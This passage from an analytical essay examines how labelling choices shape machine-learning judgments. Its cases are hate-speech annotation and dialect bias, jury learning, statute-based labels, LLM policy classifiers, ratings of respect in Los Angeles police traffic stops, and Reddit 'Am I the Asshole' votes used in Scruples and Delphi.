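
The layout had less effect on the models than on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small text model, ten times on the labels from each layout and tested it on 750 other tweets with labels from all five layouts. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77%, and the others scored 79 to 80%. On hate speech, all five scored between 68 and 70%. A model did no better on test labels from its own layout than on those from another.

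One reason may be that training averages out some of the noise. The majority labels for hate speech from any two layouts agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale similar to kappa, but the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. With three people labelling each tweet, two groups would often reach different majorities even if they used the same layout, so the layout doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the labels. Models with similar accuracy could still remove different numbers of comments. An operator who sets the threshold based on the share of hate speech in the labels would get a stricter system from labels with 33.5% hate speech than from labels with 26.8%.

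### Dialect and belief

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated from the words in each tweet whether its author was writing in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in a style more typical of white users. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of this correlation may be due to the original researchers finding the tweets by starting from a list of terms associated with hate speech.

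A model trained on this collection flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the white-aligned style. Annotators had not called any of these tweets offensive, so the model did more than repeat their individual decisions. It apparently learned to treat words from the dialect as signs of offence. On the larger collection, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for the white-aligned style.

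Sap and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would change the labels. They collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different people in each. The control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, annotators said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the control group, 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. The share of answers in which annotators were offended themselves fell from 26.9% in the control group to 18.0% in the race group. The smaller fall in the dialect group was not significant.

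The extra information may have corrected a misunderstanding, since speakers of the dialect use many of these phrases without giving offence. But annotators may also have avoided the answer "offensive" for fear of seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Three quarters of their annotators were white, and a different group might have given different labels even without the extra information.

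In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. One of the anti-Black posts asked why there was no white history month.

The more strongly people denied racial inequality or resented minorities, the less racist they found anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. This belief was associated with about a third of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). People who thought hate speech harmful rated the same posts as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist (−0.44).

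The results for dialect were much weaker. People with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to call the posts in African American English racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found, however, that conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore correct the dialect problem less than one would expect, whereas telling annotators about the dialect had a clear effect.

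For anti-Black posts, though, the choice of annotators matters a lot, especially when there are few of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a team of 36 annotators who applied a platform's policy, with only three for each combination of language and country. Two of the three make a majority, so replacing one annotator can reverse the group's decision.

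### Choosing a jury

An operator who already has the labels can change whose judgment counts without hiring anyone new. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, demonstrated this on 107,620 comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0, not toxic, to 4, extremely toxic, and 17,280 people had taken part. Their method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the groups the annotator belongs to and that person's earlier ratings, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.
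2. The operator fills twelve seats by gender, race, politics or other recorded characteristics. Six might go to women and six to men, for example.
3. The program draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit that description, predicts every juror's rating and calculates each jury's average.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of 1 or more counts as toxic.

If three juries had averages of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, the median would be 1.1 and the verdict "toxic". The program also shows how many juries reached each verdict, and it can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the overall verdict. The allocation of seats could also depend on the topic, with more women for comments about women, or on jurors' experience, such as whether they have dealt with the police.

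The predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everybody. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used people's groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individual habits. This fits the finding that annotators' beliefs can matter more than their race.

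To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited moderators of online communities on Discord and Reddit and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The original annotators were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier, mostly on comments the original annotators had already disagreed about.

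The choice of jurors doesn't fully explain that figure. The standard classifier was also a less accurate predictor, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with juries that matched the original annotators. The study also doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

Whoever chooses the jurors can still decide the outcome. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could leave out the people a comment attacks, or choose racist jurors and get a racist model. A platform could also blame the jury for decisions it doesn't want to defend. The researchers suggest publishing the jury's composition and letting users contest it, as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds.

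This doesn't show which jury is right, but neither does majority voting, where the jury is whoever accepted the labelling job. I am more concerned about using juries to enforce a written policy, because the method predicts what twelve people would find toxic, and the policy may permit comments they find toxic or prohibit polite ones.

### Labelling by the law

A statute seems to settle whose opinion counts, since a legislature has already decided what to forbid. The European Union requires its member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) breaks this rule into yes-or-no questions about whether the post refers to a group or to somebody as a member of one, whether one of the listed characteristics defines that group,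 and whether the post incites hatred or violence. The post is punishable only if every answer is yes. A post urging people to shoot left-wingers incites violence but falls outside this law, because political groups are not on the list.

In a trial of the method, German prosecutors judged 156 posts. Volunteers had made up the posts, because real ones would have obliged the prosecutors to open investigations. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another, while laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed very little. Laypeople who answered the separate questions agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors.

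Two lay annotators then labelled 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. Kappa between any two of the three was 0.52 to 0.70 on whether a post targeted a protected group and on whether it incited anything, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation.

The figures don't quite support that, because the "punishable" label followed automatically from the other answers. A disagreement about either the group or the conduct could change the result. Kappa also tends to be low when violations are rare. The two laypeople reached the same result on 868 of the 1,000 posts, yet their kappa was 0.33.

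The annotators disagreed most clearly about "inciting hatred". Kappa for that question was 0.11 between the two laypeople, 0.39 between one layperson and the lawyer, and 0.00 between the other and the lawyer, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for "inciting violence". German courts require that the post be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude and that its author intend this, so contempt alone is not enough. Even with the statute broken into questions, annotators still have to apply that standard to answer the one about hatred.

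Legal training doesn't always produce agreement either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people trained in law or criminology to judge 100 tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. Earlier annotators had labelled all the tweets hateful. Average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian and 0.43 for British. All three experts agreed that a tweet was prosecutable in only 4 cases under Greek law, 9 under Italian and 8 under British. For the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", two experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third took account of the political climate and the Mexican border and judged it prosecutable.

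The German prosecutors may have agreed with each other more because they were using a law they applied every day and judging invented posts that needed little background. Korre and colleagues' experts, two of whom were still students, read translations of three countries' laws and judged real tweets without their context.

In both studies, illegal speech was a much narrower category than offensive speech. Of the 425 tweets that Zufall and colleagues took from an earlier project's "abuse" and "insult" categories, fewer than 1% were punishable. A model trained on labels for offensiveness would therefore be poor at identifying illegal speech.

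Language models make a similar mistake. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested six of them on Zufall and colleagues' posts, using three kinds of prompt: a bare question about the German statute; its full text, with definitions and instructions to reason through each element; and one question per element, with a program combining the answers. The table gives precision (the share of flagged posts that were labelled punishable), then recall (the share of posts labelled punishable that the model flagged).

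| Model | Bare question | Full text and definitions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 86% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37% / 91% | 34% / 99% | 83% / 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% / 97% | 29% / 100% | 73% / 14% |

Giving the models the full law did little to stop them flagging legal posts, but asking about each element of the offence separately did. Separate questions had the opposite effect with the dress code, where any one feature was enough for a violation. The German offence requires several elements together, so a mistaken "no" to one can make a model miss a punishable post. A model that recognised each of three required elements 90% of the time, independently, would catch 73% (0.9³) of punishable posts, whereas GPT-5 mini caught 14%.

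The gains may be smaller in practice. The labels came from answers to separate questions similar to those the method uses, which favours the method, and von Cossel left out the 132 posts on which the laypeople disagreed. On the lawyer's labels, the best precision was 62%, and only nine of the test posts were punishable. Zufall and colleagues' labels also follow the EU's minimum standard, whereas German law protects some further groups, such as refugees, and requires that a post be suited to disturbing the public peace, so some apparent errors may reflect differences between the two standards. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind the method, and the models are no longer recent.

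Legal detail in the prompt can help with other offences. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reports that concrete legal knowledge and a few examples improved results on German defamation law.

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), legal experts labelled posts against eleven definitions. As Korre and colleagues describe the task, a post counts as a violation if it breaches any of the eleven. This is the same logic as the dress code's, and it carries the same risk that mistakes add up to false positives.

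### Perspective API and models that read a policy

Perspective API, a Google service that many websites and researchers have used, learned from annotators' ratings to score the toxicity of comments. In an example from Sap and colleagues' 2019 study, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. Their later study found that its scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people with strong racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

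According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, and Google will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement. Researchers who used its scores as a measure will then find it hard to repeat their measurements.

One possible replacement is a model that reads the operator's policy each time it judges a comment. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in 2025, and Mistral has since released a smaller model called Shieldstral. Operators write the policy themselves, whereas Perspective's users had to accept the judgments of annotators they had not chosen.

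Evaluators still have to make choices that can affect the verdict. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a model that receives no policy at run time with seven open models, including both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. Six of the seven received the same 14-category policy. The evaluators followed each specialised model's instructions on where to put the policy, and they stated the task twice for the general-purpose models so that the models would not mistake the conversation under review for instructions.

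When Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral on Bluesky posts, they gave it the full policy but asked about each of ten kinds of harm separately. They labelled a post safe if every score fell below 0.5, and otherwise gave it the label for the highest-scoring harm. Asking once about the whole policy, or using a threshold of 0.7, could have produced different verdicts from the same model and policy.

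A written policy therefore saves the operator much of the relabelling. But somebody still has to decide what the policy forbids and what its vague words mean. Annotators used to make these decisions one comment at a time. Von Cossel similarly argues that, with statutes, bias moves from the model's reasoning into the choices of the people who write the questions and select the legal material. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read policies, includes a scenario about whether a user's repeated provocative posts are harassment or legitimate debate, and a policy that bans harassment without defining it would leave that judgement to the model.

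The problem remains in the test set, where the way labels were made affects how well a model appears to follow the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for judging images under changing policies, makes its labels by applying explicit rules to attributes settled by vote. These labels are easy to check and to update when the rules change. But they resemble the descriptive labels for meals and dogs, so a model could score well on such a test and still be stricter than the moderators it is supposed to assist.

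For a policy with vague terms, it would be safer to test against judgments from people who have read the whole policy, and to keep their individual answers. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline each label is based on, which most projects don't do. If the operator later rewrites the rule on threats, for example, it can find the test comments whose labels were based on the old wording and have people judge them again.

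## Police traffic stops: annotators with different experience of the police

The Everyday Respect project, led by researchers at the University of Southern California, is training models to rate how respectfully officers and drivers treat each other during traffic stops in Los Angeles. The project set out to record disagreements between annotators, which most labelling projects try to settle. Its latest model predicts how a person with a particular background would rate a stop.

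Earlier work used one scale for everybody. For *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate short samples of officers' speech, and used the ratings to build a model that scored officers' language from transcripts. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black people than to white people, even after the researchers allowed for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop. But a single score can't show whether officers and drivers would interpret the same words differently.

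### The stops and the labelling guide

The Los Angeles researchers took a random sample of about 1,000 stops that police officers recorded on body-worn cameras between September 2021 and September 2022. Half involved a search. This gave the researchers plenty of searches to study, but an average over the whole sample won't describe a typical stop unless officers search somebody in half of all stops. In March 2022, the police department restricted stops in which officers use a minor violation as a pretext to investigate something else. Arnold Ventures' *Grant Recipient* describes the team's plan to compare stops before and after this change.

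Before anyone labelled the footage, the researchers asked people what makes a traffic stop good. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) reports a representative survey of over 2,000 residents, interviews, focus groups and rides with officers on patrol. *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles* (Graham, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team also read the department's training materials and attended traffic-stop training at the police academy. People mentioned respect more often than any other feature of a good stop, according to *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), the Everyday Respect Project's slides for the city's Board of Police Commissioners.

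The fieldwork determined what annotators looked for. Community groups worried about officers who imply that a driver doesn't belong in the neighbourhood, so annotators recorded such remarks. Officers often talked about the verbal abuse they receive, so annotators recorded insults from both sides. The list has 73 actions by officers and 46 by drivers. Some are close to plain facts, such as whether the officer gave a reason for the stop. Annotators could also answer "not obvious from video", because cameras start late and miss things outside the frame.

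Annotators rated how respectful the officer and the driver each were, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and explained each rating in their own words. The researchers also compiled a rubric listing behaviour that people mention when they explain such ratings. It covers emotions (warmth or hostility), professionalism (a greeting or a mocking tone) and communication (explaining or interrupting), plus circumstances such as a driver's threats. The rubric has no weights, so it can't be used to calculate how far interruptions offset a polite greeting.

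### Three groups of annotators

Golazizian and colleagues recruited people affiliated with the police, people who had been arrested or incarcerated (the "justice-impacted" group), and residents with neither background. They did so because their fieldwork and earlier research suggested that contact with police and courts affects what people regard as respectful. Graham and colleagues also argue for including different groups on political grounds. Developers have little incentive to consult drivers, because police departments buy the tools and control the footage, and a single "ground truth" has historically favoured the views of the powerful.

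The 2026 paper uses 1,362 annotations from 27 people.

| Group | Annotators | Annotations | Average rating of officers | Average rating of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 5 | 300 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Justice-impacted | 2 | 190 | 4.07 | 4.03 |
| Neither | 20 | 872 | 3.61 | 3.65 |

Each video had between one and four annotators, and the groups did not all rate the same stops, so the raw averages may mislead. The researchers therefore used a regression, which in outline treats each rating as a sum:

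rating = baseline + group effect + effects of the annotator's age, gender and race + effects of the people in the stop + the annotator's personal leaning + error

Justice-impacted annotators rated officers 0.55 points higher than annotators with neither background did (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.90), and police-affiliated annotators rated them 0.53 points higher (0.14 to 0.91). Police-affiliated annotators also rated drivers 0.84 points higher (0.20 to 1.47), but justice-impacted annotators' ratings of drivers did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. Annotators' age, gender and race had no significant main effects on either rating. Golazizian and colleagues conclude that experience of the justice system is the main influence on how annotators interpret respect.

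The data can't support that conclusion for people who have been arrested, because only two of them took part. They made an average of 95 annotations each, which gives a good measure of how generously these two people rate, but more ratings from them would reveal nothing about anybody else. The regression allows for personal leanings, but two people are too few to show how much those leanings vary within their group, so it relies on the variation among the other annotators. If both happened to be generous raters, their generosity would look like an effect of arrest. They had also accepted a job watching police videos at police headquarters, which many people with an arrest record might refuse.

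The result for the five police-affiliated annotators is also uncertain. On average, they rated officers only 0.08 points higher than people with neither background did, and the difference grew to half a point after the adjustments. The adjusted estimate could be right if, for example, these annotators happened to rate worse stops, but it depends heavily on the regression.

The police-affiliated and formerly incarcerated groups both gave higher average ratings than the third group, to officers and drivers alike. The seven people in these two groups may simply have rated everyone higher, which would explain what surprised the researchers: former officers were generous to drivers, and formerly incarcerated people were generous to officers. Race may still matter, since 27 annotators are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

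A better test would need more people from each group. Graham, one of the project's leaders, estimates in a recruitment notice that watching and rating a video takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the project has paid annotators between $17.28 and $30 an hour. At those rates, having twenty people with an arrest record rate the same 100 videos would cost roughly $17,000 to $60,000 in wages.

### Predicting one annotator's rating

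The project's model estimates

P(rating, reason | transcript, annotator)

Golazizian and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt that contains the transcript and describes the annotator. In one example, the model has to answer as a 28-year-old Black woman who has worked in law enforcement or has relatives who have.
2. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to reproduce the rating and reason that each annotator had given. This step is called fine-tuning.
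3. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to compare reasons. It reads a reason and answers yes or no for each item in the rubric, such as whether the reason mentions an interruption. It does this for the human's reason and for the predicted one, and the overlap gives a score.
4. They trained the model further on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. This is preference training.

In a simplified example of the third step, an annotator's reason includes a greeting, an explanation and an interruption, while the model's reason includes a greeting, an explanation and warmth. Two of the three points in each reason match, so precision and recall are both two thirds. The paper combines them into a single score called F1, which reaches 100% only if the two reasons contain exactly the same points. Wording doesn't affect the score, so "he cut her off" and "he kept interrupting" count as the same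 point.

The researchers tried two ways of making the pairs for preference training. One treats the annotator's own answer as better and another annotator's answer to the same stop as worse, which teaches the model to keep their views apart. The other prefers human reasons, or paraphrases of them, to generated reasons that miss too many rubric items or invent them. It rejects unfounded mentions of warmth and empathy in particular, because models tend to produce generic praise. This method yielded 10,612 pairs. The penalty for each pair is

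−log σ(0.1 × (gain for the better answer − gain for the worse answer))

An answer's gain is the increase in the logarithm of its probability since preference training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. Preference training with the rubric then raised the score for reasons about officers from 65.3% to 67.4%, and for reasons about drivers from 68.1% to 69.9%, with little overall change in the accuracy of the ratings. The results for officers varied by group:

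| Group | Average rating error after fine-tuning | Score for reasons after fine-tuning | Score for reasons after rubric preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 0.74 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Justice-impacted | 0.35 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Neither | 0.57 | 64.0% | 66.4% |

A model that was one step off on 57% of ratings and exactly right on the rest would have an error of 0.57. Rubric preference training reduced the error for police-affiliated annotators to 0.70 but increased it to 0.64 for people with neither background, so better reasons did not always come with better ratings. For drivers, the score for reasons rose 3.5 points to 73.2% for the justice-impacted group. Pairs that contrasted one annotator with another worked best for the police-affiliated group, raising its score from 73% to 76%.

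The researchers emphasise that the justice-impacted group gained most. But they tested the model on a tenth of the conversations, which would contain only about 19 of that group's 190 annotations. A gain of two or three points on so few could easily be chance. The group's ratings also varied less than any other group's, which makes them easier to predict. And if the group's two annotators differ in age, gender or race, the model can use the description in the prompt to tell them apart. It may have learned the habits of two individuals, and learning individuals' habits also accounted for much of the accuracy of jury learning.

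Improvement on the rubric score is also partly expected, because the researchers used the same rubric to select the training pairs and to grade the results. The reasons do seem informative, though. When the researchers removed any mention of the rating, other language models could still infer the exact rating from an annotator's reason about 60% of the time, and their wrong answers were usually only one step off.

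Some of the remaining errors probably occur because the annotators watched the video, while the model was given only the transcript. A transcript of "step out of the car, sir" doesn't show whether it was friendly or sarcastic. The team plans to add sound and images.

### The report to the police commissioners

Benjamin Graham presented the project's first findings to the Board of Police Commissioners on December 16, 2025. They came entirely from human annotators, 42 of whom had spent 13,000 hours on 1,743 videos. The slides describe the modelling as ongoing and "NOT part of today's presentation".

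Annotators found both officers and drivers less respectful in stops with searches. They recorded insults by officers in 26 stops, 20 of which involved a search, and insults by drivers in 52 stops, 40 of which involved a search. The frequency of insults by either did not vary with the driver's race. LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops* reports that, when there was no search, officers treated Black drivers more respectfully than Hispanic drivers, and drivers who appeared wealthier more respectfully than those who appeared poorer. The researchers found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers.

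They also found no significant differences by race or wealth in stops with searches. But those comparisons included only 17 white drivers and 9 drivers who looked wealthy, so even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. In stops without searches, the wealthy group had 15 drivers.

Annotators also rated stops as more legitimate when they rated the officers as more respectful. This doesn't prove that politeness makes a stop legitimate, because an annotator who disliked a stop for some other reason may have marked it down on both questions.

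According to the slides, the aim was to describe patterns across the 1,000 stops, without judging officers' behaviour in any single stop. However, Graham told LAist that departments could use such a tool to find respectful officers for promotion or training posts, which would mean judging individuals. People in the dress-code experiment gave different answers when asked for a verdict, so annotators who were describing stops for a study might have rated some of them differently if an officer's promotion had depended on it. A department that wants to use the ratings this way should first collect some from annotators who know that an officer's promotion depends on their answers.

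A police captain told the commissioners that the department looked forward to using the research to bring about "actionable change". LAist reported that it was still uncertain whether the department would adopt the model. The Everyday Respect Project plans to apply its models to about 30,000 stops and release them publicly.

### Three predicted ratings or one official standard

Suppose the model predicts that police-affiliated people would rate an officer's respectfulness 4, justice-impacted people 2 and everyone else 3. The average is 3, "neither respectful nor disrespectful", which hides the disagreement the project was meant to measure. Weighting the groups by their share of the city's population would instead estimate what a typical resident would think, and would give the smaller groups little influence.

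For one stop, though, the differences between the three ratings may be meaningless, because the average errors for officers are about 0.4 to 0.7 points, as large as most of the group effects in the regression. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of stops, so the ratings are better suited to questions such as whether a training course improved officers' manners in the eyes of all three groups. Averaging over more stops won't correct for having had two unusual annotators, however.

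A single official standard has clear advantages when an officer's career is at stake. Officers can learn in advance what the department expects, supervisors can apply the same test to everyone, and an officer can appeal against a mistake. With three ratings, a department could quote whichever one suited it.

Denerstein, the independent monitor of New York City's police, submitted *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026) to a federal court. Its researchers, including Voigt, trained models on encounters that retired judges and the monitor's staff had classified by a single standard, New York law. The law distinguishes a stop from a conversation that the person is free to leave, and officers must report every stop. On test sets where guessing would score 50%, the models scored 91.0% at separating properly documented stops from low-level encounters, but only 72.9% at detecting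 stops that officers had not reported as such and 71.6% at separating lawful stops from unlawful ones.

At 72.9% accuracy, the model is not accurate enough to decide that an officer broke the rules, but it can help reviewers choose which videos to watch. The quarter of the monitor's audit sample that the models rated most likely to be stops contained over half of the unreported stops. This is useful because, according to Vital City, the department records nearly five million videos a year and a monitor can review only a couple of thousand.

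A single standard makes sense in New York because a court has to decide whether an officer detained somebody, even if the officer and the civilian saw it differently. Respect has no comparable legal definition. If a police department wrote one, it would be choosing whose reactions count, and it is not neutral in disputes between officers and civilians.

A department could instead turn the less disputed parts of respect into rules, such as giving the reason for every stop and never insulting a driver. A model can detect relatively easily whether an officer gave a reason, according to the Everyday Respect Project, and a supervisor can check this on the video. Training can also change this behaviour. *Body-Worn Camera Research* summarises a 2024 study by Camp and colleagues in which officers in Oakland, California, explained the reason for a stop more often after a course on fair treatment.

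The department could then use the predicted ratings to help test its rules, if it had recruited enough annotators from each group. If officers began to explain every stop and the ratings rose for two groups but not the third, the department could read the third group's reasons to find out what the rules had missed.

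## Everyday quarrels: forum votes as verdicts of fault

On "Am I the Asshole", a forum on the website Reddit, people describe a dispute with a relative, flatmate or colleague and ask whether they were in the wrong, and strangers vote in the comments. The Los Angeles researchers paid their annotators and recorded their backgrounds, but these voters are unpaid and a reader of the votes can't tell who they are. Researchers have used the posts and votes to train models that assign blame, and more recently to test language models.

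### From comments to labels

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes from the forum, all dating from November 2018 to April 2019. In one story, the author opened the door to a salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it before the salesperson could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters sided with the author.

Voters use five codes, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) spells out. The shares in the table come from the votes on 2,500 of the stories.

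| Code | Meaning on the forum | Label in Scruples | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| INFO | More information needed | More information needed | 2.1% |

A program searched for these codes in every comment that replied directly to a post. If a comment contained two codes, the program took the first, unless a word such as "but" came between them and suggested a change of mind. On 625 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the program's F1 score averaged 92% over the five labels. Each story's label was the code with the most votes. Scruples also keeps the full tally, so engineers can instead train models on each label's share of the votes.

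One of these conversions may go further than the voters intended. In the salesperson's case, seven votes of "not the asshole" became a finding that he was in the wrong, although he had only knocked. Some voters may have meant only that the author had done nothing wrong, even though the forum has a separate code for quarrels in which nobody is at fault. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a comparison of people's and language models' judgments, instead converts the same code to "acceptable", which applies only to the author.

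Half the stories have eight votes or fewer, while a few have thousands. Eight votes give only a rough idea of what the community thinks. If six of eight voters blame the author, the share of all members who would blame the author could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%, even if the eight were a random sample.

Lourie and colleagues estimated how well a forecaster could predict the votes if it knew exactly what share of the community would choose each label. Its average logarithmic penalty, a measure engineers use in training, would still be 0.74. The penalty for predicting a fair coin toss is 0.69, so a vote on these stories is, on average, about as hard to predict as a coin toss. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites Scruples as evidence that many everyday norms lack a strict consensus.

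A model's answer of 50% is ambiguous when people are this divided. It could mean that half the voters will blame the author, or that nearly all will agree but the model can't tell which way. Lourie and colleagues separated the two by having the model produce a positive number, α, for each label:

predicted share for a label = its α / sum of all the α values

With two labels, values of 50 and 50 predict an even split with confidence. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 also average to 50%, but they mean the vote will probably be lopsided in an unknown direction. An operator could use this difference to send divisive quarrels to a person and collect more training examples of the second kind. But the change improved the model's predictions only slightly, and ordinary proportional labels did about as well.

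### Who tells the story and who votes

Lourie and colleagues chose the forum because they wanted real events. People paid to invent examples tend to leave patterns that a model can exploit. Fiction and news reports give a distorted picture of everyday life, although the forum does too.

The votes are based on one person's account. The salesperson never gave his side, and authors can leave out whatever makes them look bad, even unintentionally. Authors also edit their posts in reply to comments. Scruples uses the original text, which a bot saves, so that a model can't learn the verdict from an edit. Some voters may therefore have responded to details that the model never receives.

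People also choose which quarrels to post. Few will ask strangers about a dispute in which everyone agrees who was at fault, and those who feel wronged may be keener to ask than those who feel guilty. Suppose we pick one person from each of 1,000 quarrels, and half of these people are at fault. If 18% of those who were wronged write a post, but only 10% of those at fault do, the first group will write 90 posts and the second 50, so the other person will be at fault in 64% of the posts. In Scruples, "the other person is wrong" received 65% of the votes that blamed just one side. That doesn't prove that people post in these proportions, since accounts that flatter the poster would have the same effect, but it does make the figure an unreliable estimate of how often the person complaining is right.

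These are selective labels of a kind, except that the people involved do the selecting instead of a judge or a caseworker.

The voters are also self-selected. Talat, Blix and colleagues point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. The people who comment on a story are those it interested or annoyed. They can read earlier comments before voting, although the reply form is above the comments on the page. If early votes influence later ones, eight votes contain less information than eight independent opinions, and the estimate for the perfect forecaster will be somewhat inaccurate because it assumes that votes are independent.

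This matters little if the model is only used to predict how the forum will vote, but it would matter a great deal if an employer used the model to decide complaints between colleagues, where both sides have a right to be heard.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action and received a short moral judgment, such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported over four million queries.

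Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work, list four sources:

| Source | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
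| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts with labels for offensive implications | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut moral situations | 21,000 |

The first release could also compare two actions, using a second part of Scruples. In that part, crowd workers chose the less ethical of two randomly paired actions, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs.

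Many of the situations in Delphi's training data came from the forum, but the verdicts on them came from crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. Where the sources describe them, these workers were mostly white and American.

The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, put the number of rules in Social Chemistry at 292,000, most of them labelled by only one person each. Jiang and colleagues produced further examples by reversing judgments, attaching actions to different contexts, turning statements into questions and varying the punctuation. These changes help a model handle different phrasings but add no new opinions.

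The reported accuracy is 92.8%. On the same test, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 of them. These figures come from majority votes by three crowd workers per answer on whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. The test is easier than it sounds, because people can find two opposite answers to a disputed question plausible.

Delphi handled some changes of context well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Other changes produced nonsense. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi classed spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi classed "becoming a robot" as bad but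 "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Delphi also gave visitors racist and sexist answers, and some that approved of genocide.

Jiang and colleagues systematically measured how often Delphi failed to recognise human rights. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was highest, at 6%, for descriptions of social and economic status, such as "homeless people". When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

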